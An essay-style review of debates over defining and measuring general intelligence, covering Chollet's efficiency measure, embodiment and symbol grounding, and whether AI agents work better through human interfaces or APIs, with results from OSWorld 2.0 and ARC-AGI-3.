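In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, argues that researchers should stop looking for an absolute scale of intelligence and deliberately use a human one. He first separates skill from intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must be good at learning, and would probably learn other things well too. A program's skill at chess isn't evidence that it learns well, because its developers can produce that skill by building in their own knowledge or supplying unlimited practice data.

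His objection to an absolute scale draws on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s. The theorem shows that any two problem-solving methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts the same. Suppose a source has produced 0, 0, 0, and one program predicts another 0 while a second predicts a 1. If all continuations are equally likely, each program will be right half the time, so noticing the pattern doesn't help.

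Critics had already used this theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter correctly replied that it doesn't apply to their measure, which gives simple environments more weight. Chollet also accepts that the problems in our universe aren't a uniform sample of all possible problems. He concludes from the theorem that a learner has to start with assumptions that suit it to some problems and not others.

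He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so "fitness" is a meaningful concept, but even the fittest person can't survive on the surface of Venus. The mind has similar limits. People can look at a few points on a map and find a nearly shortest route through them. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They do well at navigation puzzles in two dimensions, less well in three, and can't really handle four.

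Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. Roughly, each task contributes this amount:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The system's score is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Priors are the share of a good solution that the system contains at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the solution still missing given both the starting system and the simplest program that handles the training examples. All three depend on the lengths of shortest programs, as K does.

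Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task that has a difficulty of 0.6 for both, and each is scored by dividing that difficulty by the sum of its priors and experience. If the first has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, it scores 0.6/0.3 = 2. If the second has priors of 0.3 and experience of 0.6, it scores 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. The first system counts as three times as intelligent on this task, although a user who saw only the finished work couldn't tell them apart.

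That ratio doesn't refer to people until someone chooses the range of tasks and the value of each one. To measure human-like intelligence, Chollet would give no value to tasks that are irrelevant to human life. To measure bat-like intelligence, a biologist could use the same formula but value the tasks that matter to a bat. Like the universal measure, Chollet's formula assumes a particular universal machine, a particular set of possible inputs and outputs, and a particular way of scoring each answer.

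His practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is a set of grid puzzles. It assumes only the knowledge that psychologists think infants have, about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry, and it uses no language or learned symbols. ARC avoids most of the office skills in the AGI Score, but the knowledge it assumes is still human. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

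Other critics object to reducing intelligence to learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether it is the whole of it. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) proposes measuring learning efficiency as useful structure gained per unit of energy lost. A trained system that has stopped learning has zero efficiency on this measure, but the paper points out that this doesn't make its intelligence zero. Chollet's measure calls for a similar distinction between skill and the efficiency of acquiring it. A company that wants its accounts done correctly needs skill, and how much practice that skill took matters only if the tax rules change and new ones have to be learned.

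*A Matter of Time* (2026) objects on biological grounds that in standard AI tests, an examiner supplies the tasks and the system doesn't have to keep itself alive. It therefore multiplies a version of Chollet's efficiency by a measure of how well the system maintains the conditions for its own survival. This makes living things, rather than humans, the model for general intelligence. An AI in a data centre whose staff handle the power and repairs would presumably get little credit for survival.

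Chollet concludes that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary". His argument establishes that a measure needs some range of tasks, and the rigged reference machine illustrates well what can happen when nobody defends the choice, but neither shows that the range must be human. He chooses human-relevant tasks because, he says, they are the only ones that researchers can meaningfully assess "at this time", a practical reason that could stop being true. "Human-relevant" is also broader than "what humans can do". For example, predicting the shapes of proteins matters a great deal to people, even though the best program does it far better than they can.

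### Is Magnus Carlsen any good at chess?

Chollet thinks that people are specialised, but that AI researchers should still measure machines against them. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun agree that people are specialised but reject using them as the measure for machines.

They describe two reasons for calling people general. A typical adult can do many kinds of things, such as plan, walk, use tools and think abstractly. And humanity as a whole can train somebody for almost any job, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues call both reasons circular, because they define generality by what people can do and then discover that people have it. They think that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and that people don't notice the rest. (They cite Moravec's paradox, that many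 things people find easy are hard to automate.)

Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. They argue that he is good at chess only by human standards, because an ordinary computer can run a program that easily beats him. They add that some animals navigate by echolocation, which people can't do nearly as well.

The example shows that the best human performance is not the upper limit, even at a game people invented and have studied for centuries. This counts against treating "human-level" as the end of the scale. It is much weaker evidence that people aren't general, because generality is about the range of tasks someone can handle. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reprogrammed it. A newer program that learns by playing against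 itself could learn the new rules too. Whether it would learn them faster than Carlsen might depend on whether speed is measured in hours or in games played.

Goldfeder and colleagues also use the No Free Lunch theorem to argue that no system can be good at every computable task. They restate it in terms of energy: if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. But this is a different argument from the theorem, and it assumes that every task needs its own share. Tasks with a common structure can share a solution, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge when they say that training on related tasks can help. For example, a child who learns to add in columns can do any of infinitely many whole-number sums without learning each one separately.

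They use the same argument to reject Legg and Hutter's definition as "not feasible", since no finite system could perform strongly in every computable environment. But the formula doesn't require that. It ranks agents by their performance across these environments, with nearly all the weight on simple ones. Their point that definitions should be easy to test is a better criticism, because nobody can calculate an agent's score, Υ, exactly.

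Goldfeder and colleagues' evidence from engineering is stronger than their use of the theorem. Training one model on several tasks can make it worse at some of them if the tasks compete for the same capacity. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, made major progress because its designers built it for that one problem. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that the AI that predicts protein structures shouldn't also be the one that folds laundry. Yet they also count a model as specialised if it sends different questions to different internal parts. By that standard, one specialised system could do both jobs, and a buyer might reasonably call it general.

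### General, universal or adaptable

They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as a new goal for the field. An SAI could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills rather than by a long list of abilities, because the number of possible skills is endless.

SAI clearly improves on definitions based on matching people by giving credit for abilities no person has. But half of its definition still consists of human tasks and human performance. The other half depends on "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave undefined. They mention economic value and social agreement as possibilities, both of which depend on what people want. It is also unclear how much an SAI must be able to learn. The paper's abstract limits the human tasks to important ones,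 while the formal definition includes all of them, a very broad requirement for a proposal that favours specialisation.

Speed alone is also an incomplete measure, because a system could learn a "new" skill in seconds if its developers had already trained it on something almost identical. Chollet included priors and experience in his formula to account for this, and SAI would need something similar.

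The argument about whether human intelligence is general had already become public on the social network X in December 2025. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, wrote that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, replied that Hassabis was right. As Goldfeder and colleagues present Hassabis's case, general intelligence doesn't require success in every environment, and the brain is general in the sense that a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

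Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing the two ideas, because they think people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is even approximately equivalent to a Turing machine. Even if it is, they say, this matters little, because real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They argue that people feel general because they can't see their blind spots.

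Hassabis is right that "general" doesn't have to mean "unlimited". A general hospital treats a wide range of illnesses, but not all of them. Goldfeder and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, and that belief in human generality has led people to define AGI as an imitation of humans. That is a good reason to choose the standard for AGI carefully, but it doesn't make the word "general" contradictory.

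The Turing-machine argument is less successful. Someone with enough paper and patience could carry out any program by hand, but a laptop with enough memory could also run any program, and nobody thinks this makes the laptop intelligent. Being able to carry out a procedure is different from being able to discover it. Even if a brain could eventually learn anything computable, that would leave open Chollet's question of how much experience it would need.

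The reply about the tiny fraction of problems also proves too much, because every physical system, including any SAI that anyone ever builds, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Most of those problems have no pattern to learn, so we learn little about a mind from its failure at them. We would learn more by comparing people and machines on structured problems that neither had seen before, and measuring the data, time and energy each used.

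## Does general intelligence need a body?

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence and Chollet's both apply to a system without a body, as long as it can receive inputs and produce outputs. Some philosophers and roboticists think such a system could never be generally intelligent. Their reasons differ because "Does intelligence need a body?" combines four questions.

Whether general intelligence needs a body depends on whether the question is about meaning, learning, physical competence or agency, and the answer to one doesn't settle the others. Suppose a system has read everything ever written about baking but has never touched flour. The question about meaning is whether it means anything by the word "sticky". The question about learning is whether it could have learned how dough behaves without handling any. The question about physical competence is whether it could knead a loaf if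 it were given arms. The question about agency is whether, without a body to feed, it would be trying to achieve anything.

### A brain in a vat

In a comment published in Nature in early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that AI already has human-level general intelligence. Johnson, in the University of California's account of the comment, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation. The next is expert work, such as gold-medal performance in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues think the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and point out that few people reach the third.

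Chen and colleagues reject the objection that AI models need bodies to be generally intelligent, calling it an anthropocentric bias. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their argument that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to them by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for being almost unable to move, though his speech synthesiser would have lowered his AGI Score. Chen and colleagues conclude that "motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence".

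Hawking's life shows that a person can keep general intelligence after losing most movement, but not that anyone could acquire it without a body. He was 21 when doctors diagnosed his illness, and he had spent two decades walking, talking and handling things. A brain in a vat raises the same doubt if it used to be in a person's body. The alien avoids this problem, but only because Chen and colleagues imagine it that way.

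Daniel Story, commenting on the post, found another weakness in the argument. Chen and colleagues use the common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. If controlling one's movements is a cognitive task, the alien may be intelligent, but it isn't AGI by that definition. The designers of AGI tests disagree about whether movement control is a cognitive task, and the alien example can't resolve that disagreement.

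### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The standard version of the argument about meaning comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990). Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language with only a Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more Chinese characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, thinks language models that learn only from text are in a very similar position. Such a model represents a word as a set of numbers that reflect which other words appear near it and which appear in similar contexts.

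Harnad's solution requires a system to connect only some basic words to the world through its senses, and it can build the rest out of those. Somebody who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn from a sentence that a zebra is a striped horse, and will then recognise the first zebra they see. This argument supports a weaker requirement than the Total Turing Test Harnad proposed in 1991, in which a machine has to match people at dealing with objects as well as at conversation. Connecting the word "horse" to horses takes a camera and the ability to sort what it captures, and many general-purpose models already accept images.

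Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, measured how much of people's sensory knowledge a language model can learn from text. They used two existing sets of ratings for about 4,400 English words. In one, 829 people rated words on seven dimensions that don't refer directly to a sense or a body part, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each thing through six senses (the usual five and sensations inside the body) and through actions of five body parts. For example, they might rate how much they experience a flower by smelling it or by moving their torso.

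Xu and colleagues gave four models nearly the same instructions. The one change was to ask how much "human beings" experience each thing, because the models kept replying that they had no body. They then checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

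| Model | Trained on | General dimensions (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Body actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text and visual data | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The models clearly did worse on the senses and on bodily action. But on sight, touch, and actions of the hand and arm, GPT-4 agreed with individual people somewhat better than those people agreed with one another. This may be because a model trained on many people's writing gives something close to an average answer, and an average usually agrees with an individual better than another individual does.

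Xu and colleagues also tested whether learning from images explained GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5. For each of the 18 dimensions, they measured how closely people's ratings followed their ratings for sight. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy a thing is to picture but only 0.01 for taste. GPT-4 had improved most on the more visual dimensions, and this pattern accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in its improvement. The figure for Gemini's improvement over PaLM was 26 per cent. These results suggest that learning from images helped, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and the companies didn't publish enough about how they trained their models for Xu and colleagues to separate the causes. The ChatGPT ratings also date from mid-2023.

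A later experiment weakens the case that the gap is a permanent effect of having no body. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, further training on people's ratings, without adding any sensors. They compared the model's whole map of words with people's. Such a map shows, for example, whether "pasta" lies nearer to "noodles" than to "roses". On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the model's score for English words rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the same score to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the score for bodily actions also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35.

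When Wu and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers instead of ratings, little of what it learned transferred to its ratings. The starting scores also cast some doubt on the idea that images explain the earlier gains. GPT-4o-mini can accept images, but before the extra training its ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, slightly worse than no relationship.

These studies show how closely models' answers match people's reports of their experience. Ratings can't establish whether a system's words connect to the world for the system itself, which was Harnad's question. Wu and colleagues' model learned to give much better answers about touch without touching anything. A sceptic can say that it only learned to copy reports from people with hands, while someone who thinks meaning is a matter of using words correctly can say that this is what learning a meaning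 involves. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that people born blind can understand and use colour words much as sighted people do, which gives the second view some support. But blind people have other senses to build on, unlike a text-only model.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that a body wouldn't solve the problem, because words have meaning within a human practice of making claims, challenging them and taking responsibility for them. If a forecaster promises a dry day, people can demand her reasons and trust her less if it rains. A robot that made the same forecast could sense the rain, but that wouldn't by itself make it answerable for the mistake. Fenoglio's argument concerns a system's standing among people, so it gives no reason to expect that a camera or legs would help.

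### Know-how and experience

Even if language can carry a great deal of sensory knowledge, it is a slow way to learn. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need about 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3. In response to this kind of complaint, Chen and colleagues argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who took a year. That is fair if general intelligence means ability, but on Chollet's measure, which rewards efficient learning, the difference is enormous. Even so, this difference doesn't show that children learn so efficiently because they have bodies, since they also start with brains that evolution has shaped over a very long time.

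The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), thought the body mattered because of know-how, which is skill that people have but can't put into words. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor recommends. An experienced driver listens to the engine and often can't say what rule she follows, and Dreyfus thought there was no such rule. He believed common sense works the same way. To understand what a chair is, for example, someone has to know how bodies bend and get tired, which people learn by having a body.

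This was a strong objection to programs made of hand-written rules, which dominated AI at the time. Neural networks don't need hand-written rules, but Fenoglio notes that Dreyfus objected to them too, because he thought they reduced intelligence to recognising patterns outside any real situation. His case against them is weaker, because a network can write a convincing sonnet although nobody could list all the rules it uses. It has therefore learned something like know-how from text. Some kinds of know-how may still require practice in a body.

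Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, thinks that Chen and colleagues attacked the wrong version of the argument. He doesn't know of any serious expert who says intelligence requires a human body, and plenty of people call some molluscs intelligent. As he understands the argument, intelligence requires receiving feedback from an environment and adapting to it. A body provides feedback all the time, but a computer can provide it too. An AI that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again is learning what works without anything most people would call a body. Conner's version is therefore a good argument that intelligence requires interaction, and a body is one way to get that.

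In *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot*, Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi (2026) found that a body can make learning much more efficient. They trained a neural network to count objects in sequence with a robot arm. With a tenth of the training data, the network with the arm was right 96.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.6 per cent for vision-only networks.

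Shangguan and colleagues then scrambled the links between what the network saw and how the arm moved. The advantage remained, so the arm wasn't helping by providing information about the objects. They conclude that it acted as a constraint that steered the network towards better solutions. If they are right, an engineer might be able to build in a similar constraint without the arm. The result also comes from one small counting task, which is very different from general reasoning.

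The evidence from larger models is mixed, but it doesn't suggest that general reasoning depends on the senses. 

*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained models on different mixtures of text, images and video. Adding visual data barely changed the models' performance on text, but adding text to a fixed amount of visual data made them better at generating images. Unlabeled video helped them answer questions about pictures.

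*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar benefit from text. The researchers kept the visual data fixed at 50 billion tokens (the chunks into which a model's data is divided) and raised the text in steps from none to 200 billion tokens. Scores rose on every measure of visual understanding. If abstract thought depended on sensory experience, we would expect pictures to help with text at least as much as text helps with pictures. The comparison isn't decisive, because people with bodies wrote the text and looking at images is very different from acting.

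Robot training comes closer to bodily experience. *Towards Predictive, Aligned, and Scalable Robot Learning* (2026) compares two versions of the model Lumo-2, one trained on robot actions and one not. The two did about equally well overall on tests of images and language, but the robot-trained version did better on a few, including one on planning from first-person video. *Embodied-R1.5* (2026) describes a model that stayed close to its original scores on seven general vision tests after training for robot tasks. It improved on two, MMMU (university-level questions with images) and ScienceQA (school science questions).

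Those two gains are the most direct evidence here that robot training might improve general reasoning, but the evidence is weak. The researchers compared the model before and after a whole programme of extra training, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from the robot tasks. A safer conclusion is that a model can learn to guide a robot without getting much worse at anything else. Together with the success of language models at mathematics and programming, these results count against the claim that a system must have a body to learn to reason, though having one might still make the learning faster.

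### Easy for a one-year-old

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He explained this contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) roughly estimates that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve visual perception, but only hundreds of thousands to improve the abilities specific to humans. People see and walk so well that they don't notice how difficult it is, but they find algebra hard because their brains have had little time to adapt to anything like it.

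The paradox is about which skills are hard to build, and it doesn't show that a reasoning machine needs a body. If anything it suggests the opposite, since machines could do some kinds of reasoning long before they could walk across a room. Part of it is also out of date, because computers now recognise objects in photographs very well. They learned this from huge collections of pictures, without physically exploring the world. Handling objects is still harder, perhaps partly because the internet has plenty of text and pictures but very little data on how firmly to grip an egg.

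Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed starting with movement. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), he described robots he had built in layers. The lowest layer stopped the robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places it could sense. Each layer connected sensing fairly directly to action, without a central map of the room, so if somebody moved a chair, the robot sensed it and steered around it.

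Brooks's approach worked well for getting around an office, and iRobot, a company he co-founded, later sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners. But Brooks also expected language and reasoning to be fairly simple to add once a machine could move and react. AI developed in nearly the reverse order. Language models learned to write and solve problems first, and engineers are now trying to connect them to robots.

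Results so far suggest that a system can learn much of what it needs for physical work before it gets a body. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes V-JEPA 2, which trained on more than a million hours of video and then on fewer than 62 hours of robot video. The same review describes a robot controller built on a model that generates video, which needed about a tenth as much data as one built on a model that links images to language. This fits its designers' view that captioned images teach a model little about physical cause and effect.

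Generating images can also help a model reason about physical problems. *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (2026) reports that models did better at paper folding and ball tracking when they generated images as they reasoned. On paper folding, these models needed less than a quarter of the training examples to match models that reasoned in words. Images didn't help on some other tasks, such as simple mazes. Where they do help, a system can get the benefit without having a body.

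In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli and Martins (2026) put a general-purpose model in charge of a real robot. GPT-5.1 received low-resolution images from the robot's point of view and chose from a fixed list of actions. It had to find its way around and touch a particular toy. They report signs of spatial reasoning and physical understanding, and say the model had no training related to having a body.

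Their study is exploratory, and OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its training data for outsiders to check that last claim. Choosing actions from a list also leaves out balance, grip and the other physical skills that Moravec's one-year-old is learning. Still, the study is good evidence that a model can learn some physical competence from other people's text and pictures and use it when given a body.

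Pothos and Widdows give a reason to treat physical skill as part of intelligence rather than as mere equipment. When a boiler breaks, they say, examiners and employers have traditionally credited intelligence to the person who writes down the fault and orders the parts, but not to the person who mends it. They think a task's complexity should count, not whether someone does it with words or hands. By that standard, a system that can't mend a boiler lacks part of general intelligence, even if it can explain every step.

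### Software and needs

Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist, argues that software has no intelligence of its own. A program is only a string of symbols until a machine interprets it, and what it does depends on the machine. He calls the opposite view "computational dualism", because it treats software as a mind separate from its hardware, much as Descartes separated the soul from the body. He supports his argument with Leike and Hutter's result that changing the reference machine can overturn a ranking of agents. He reasons that if the machine matters that much, claims about how intelligent a program is by itself can't be objective. In his view, only the whole system, connected to its surroundings, can be intelligent or act.

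Bennett is right that a program stored on an unplugged disk does nothing, and his argument supports Burnell and colleagues' decision to test whole systems. But it requires much less than a body in the usual sense. A chatbot in use already meets the requirement, because a computer in a data centre interprets its software and a text connection links it to its surroundings. Engineers also design computers so that the same program gives the same results on different machines. Changing what the program is connected to usually makes a bigger difference than changing the chip.

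Pothos and Widdows give a more demanding reason why agents need bodies: a body needs food, warmth and safety, and those needs drive behaviour. A body also lets an agent check its ideas against facts. They argue that chatbots have no needs and therefore no curiosity, which limits what chatbots could do. They list embodiment as one of four elements of intelligence, along with invention, inference and self-awareness.

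But earlier in the same paper, they say that a good notion of intelligence should recognise agents with different bodies "or no embodiment at all". The two positions are hard to reconcile. The best reading may be that the four elements explain great human achievements such as scientific theories, and that other kinds of intelligence could work differently. They do say that understanding human intelligence requires embodiment, but that intelligence in general shouldn't be tied to a particular body.

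The argument from needs also fails to distinguish having a goal from having something at stake. Hunger gives an animal a reason to act, but designers can give a program a goal without making it hungry. The power-grid controller imagined earlier would work to keep the lights on for thirty years, and it would count as an agent in the usual AI research sense. It might not care whether it succeeded, and none of the experiments with word ratings or robots tests whether a system cares. GPT-5.1 controlled a robot with wheels and a camera, but Spinelli and Martins chose the toy it drove towards.

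## Should AI systems use interfaces and bodies designed for people?

Even a system that can reason without a body needs some way to act, and its designers could give it the channels people use. Most everyday software has a graphical interface, with windows, buttons and menus designed for human eyes and hands, and buildings have stairs, door handles and shelves designed for human bodies. A system that can read a screen and move a pointer, or climb stairs and turn a handle, can use these as they are. This compatibility argument is probably the best reason to expect AI to work through human channels, including those on Amodei's list.

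Others argue instead that machines work better through channels made for machines. An application programming interface (API) is a defined set of commands that lets one program use another without a screen. Commands are fast and exact, and the owner of the service can restrict and log them.

### Booking a flight twice

Suppose someone asks an AI system to book a direct flight from London to Lisbon on 14 May for under £150. If the system works through the screen, its harness takes a screenshot of the airline's website and passes it to the model. The model locates the "From" box at, say, 412 pixels from the left and 310 from the top, and outputs a command to click there. The harness clicks, waits for the page to change and takes a new screenshot. The model types "London", a list of airports drops down, and it needs another screenshot to pick one. It continues like this through the calendar,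 the search results, a pop-up about cookies, an offer of insurance and the payment form. The booking might take 30 or 40 rounds.

If the system uses an API, it sends the airline's server one message with labelled fields for the origin, destination, date and maximum price. The server returns a list of flights, each with a price and a reference number. The system then buys the ticket with a second message. If the airline accepted the conditions and the payment details together, the system could find and buy the ticket with one message.

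The model can make mistakes using either the screen or an API. On the screen, it can misread a date, overlook a box the airline ticked in advance, or click where a button was a moment ago. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test for AI systems that operate computers, includes a booking task with a pop-up that moves. An API has no moving buttons, and a well-built server rejects an impossible date and names the faulty field. But the server accepts a wrong but valid date, and if its reply leaves out the luggage allowance, the model can't find it in the small print as it might on the screen.

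The bigger difference is in permissions. A system that works in the customer's logged-in browser can usually do whatever the customer can, including cancelling another trip. With an API, the airline could issue a key (a secret code that identifies the caller) that allows only searches and one purchase of up to £150. The server would enforce those limits regardless of the model's output. But many APIs don't offer such narrow keys, and keys can leak. *OSWorld 2.0* describes an agent that uploaded a software project as instructed and accidentally exposed a key stored in one of the project's files.

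An API call can also leave an exact record of the request and the reply. Screenshots and clicks leave a record too, but an auditor has to interpret it image by image. A screen makes supervision easier, because the user can watch and take over at any point. In one task in Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* guide, the agent selects a suite on a hotel's booking page and stops before the user enters personal information.

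### Browsing, commands or both

In *Beyond Browsing*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2024) used one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to compare the two routes on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. They built a browsing agent that clicked and typed, an API agent that wrote code to call each site's API, and a hybrid agent that could do either at every step.

In one task, the agent had to count the changes a certain user had made to a project on GitLab, a site where programmers store code. The browsing agent logged in, found the project, opened its list of changes and scrolled until it had used up its 15 steps. It then concluded that the user had made no changes. The API agent downloaded the list and counted the matching entries with three lines of code.

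The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

| Website | Quality of API | Browsing agent | API agent | Hybrid agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | Good | 12.8 | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Map | Good | 20.2 | 45.4 | 45.9 |
| Shop | Fair | 10.2 | 25.1 | 25.7 |
| Shop's management pages | Fair | 22.0 | 20.3 | 41.2 |
| Copy of Reddit | Poor | 10.4 | 18.9 | 51.9 |
| Several sites at once | | 10.4 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
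| Average | | 14.8 | 29.2 | 38.9 |

The API agent did twice as well as the browsing agent on average, and the hybrid agent, which used both methods, did better still. Nearly all the hybrid agent's advantage over the API agent came from sites where the API often lacked a necessary command. For example, one API couldn't delete reviews, so when the task was to delete a product's negative reviews, the hybrid agent found the product through the API and deleted the reviews in the browser. On GitLab, the map and the shop, adding a browser to the API improved results by less than one percentage point.

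In a sample of 100 tasks, Song and colleagues found that half were impossible through APIs alone. They also improved one of the APIs themselves. After they added 13 commands to the 18 that the Reddit copy already had, the API agent's success rate there rose from 9.4 to 18.9 per cent. The experiment therefore supports using APIs where somebody has built good ones, and it supports the compatibility argument everywhere else.

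The experiment has an important limit as a test of interfaces designed for people, because the browsing agent read a text outline of each page's links and buttons instead of looking at the screen. Many language models weren't familiar with this kind of outline. GPT-4o is also an old model, and later ones are much better at using screens.

A website with no public API may still have a private one, since the page in the browser often fetches its data from a server. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) proposes that agents find these private APIs and share them with one another. This would weaken the compatibility argument for websites, but a site's owner may never have agreed to this use and could change the API without warning.

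Engineers can also design an interface for the model itself. In 2024, the SWE-agent project at Princeton University gave a language model its own commands for repairing software. The commands showed the model only part of a file at a time, and the editor rejected changes that contained syntax errors. The model fixed more bugs this way than through an ordinary command line. Command lines use text, which suits machines well, but their designers made them for human programmers, who know roughly where they are in a file.

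### Long jobs on a real desktop

*OSWorld 2.0*, from June 2026, tests much longer jobs. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One task is to file an expenses claim. The system has to read a guide, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges and get the employee's details from an old report. A new email changes the task partway through, and the system should ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting the claim.

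The models worked from screenshots of the computer and could take up to 500 steps. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks and cost about $72 per task.

The models handled individual actions such as clicking well. Their main problems were that they lost track of conditions, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. A better interface wouldn't fix most of these problems. If a system loses track of a customer's budget, an airline's API can't help unless someone has already set the spending limit in the API key.

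The models also bypassed the graphical interface designed for people when they could. GPT-5.5 spent 78 per cent of its effort on code, APIs and files. It did well on tasks with structured interfaces but struggled when a condition appeared only on the visible page. Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between programming and the graphical interface. Models that kept switching between the two more often failed completely. This isn't strong evidence that switching causes failure, because the analysis covers one run per model and weaker models may switch more.

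OpenAI later published a score of 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. This is a partial score, so it can't be compared with the 20.6 per cent, which is a full-completion score. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed, while the full-completion score counts only tasks in which the system passes every checkpoint. Tasks average about 27 checkpoints. If a system had a 95 per cent chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, independently of the others, its partial score would average 95 per cent, but it would complete only about a quarter of its tasks.

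Claude Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8 per cent is a closer comparison. But Steel.dev, which keeps a table of published results, notes that OpenAI used a later version of the test and only some of its tasks.

Two other companies have reported both kinds of score for their own systems. Simular's agent Sai got a partial score of 73.0 per cent and completed 28.25 per cent of tasks, at $15.70 per task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 77.9 per cent and completed 41.7 per cent. Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading, and Simular helped write the benchmark. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) noted in early September that the official table hadn't changed since 25 June. Systems have probably improved since then, but it's hard to tell by how much.

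Some newer tests treat the screen as one channel among several. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes WeaveBench, which has 114 tasks that combine graphical interfaces, command lines, code and web browsing. This mix is closer to how a competent office worker uses a computer, and to how the models in *OSWorld 2.0* already behaved.

### One model, two scores

The harness also determines how much of its earlier work a model can use, which can matter as much as what it can see and click. The effect can be large on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's grid puzzles. The test consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize, which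 runs the test, published both scores in September 2026.

Playing a game takes many separate requests to the model. The Standard harness carries forward the notes the model chooses to write for itself. The Provider Adapter also carries forward the model's private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets long, the adapter uses compaction, which replaces older material with a shorter version so that the model can build on its earlier work.

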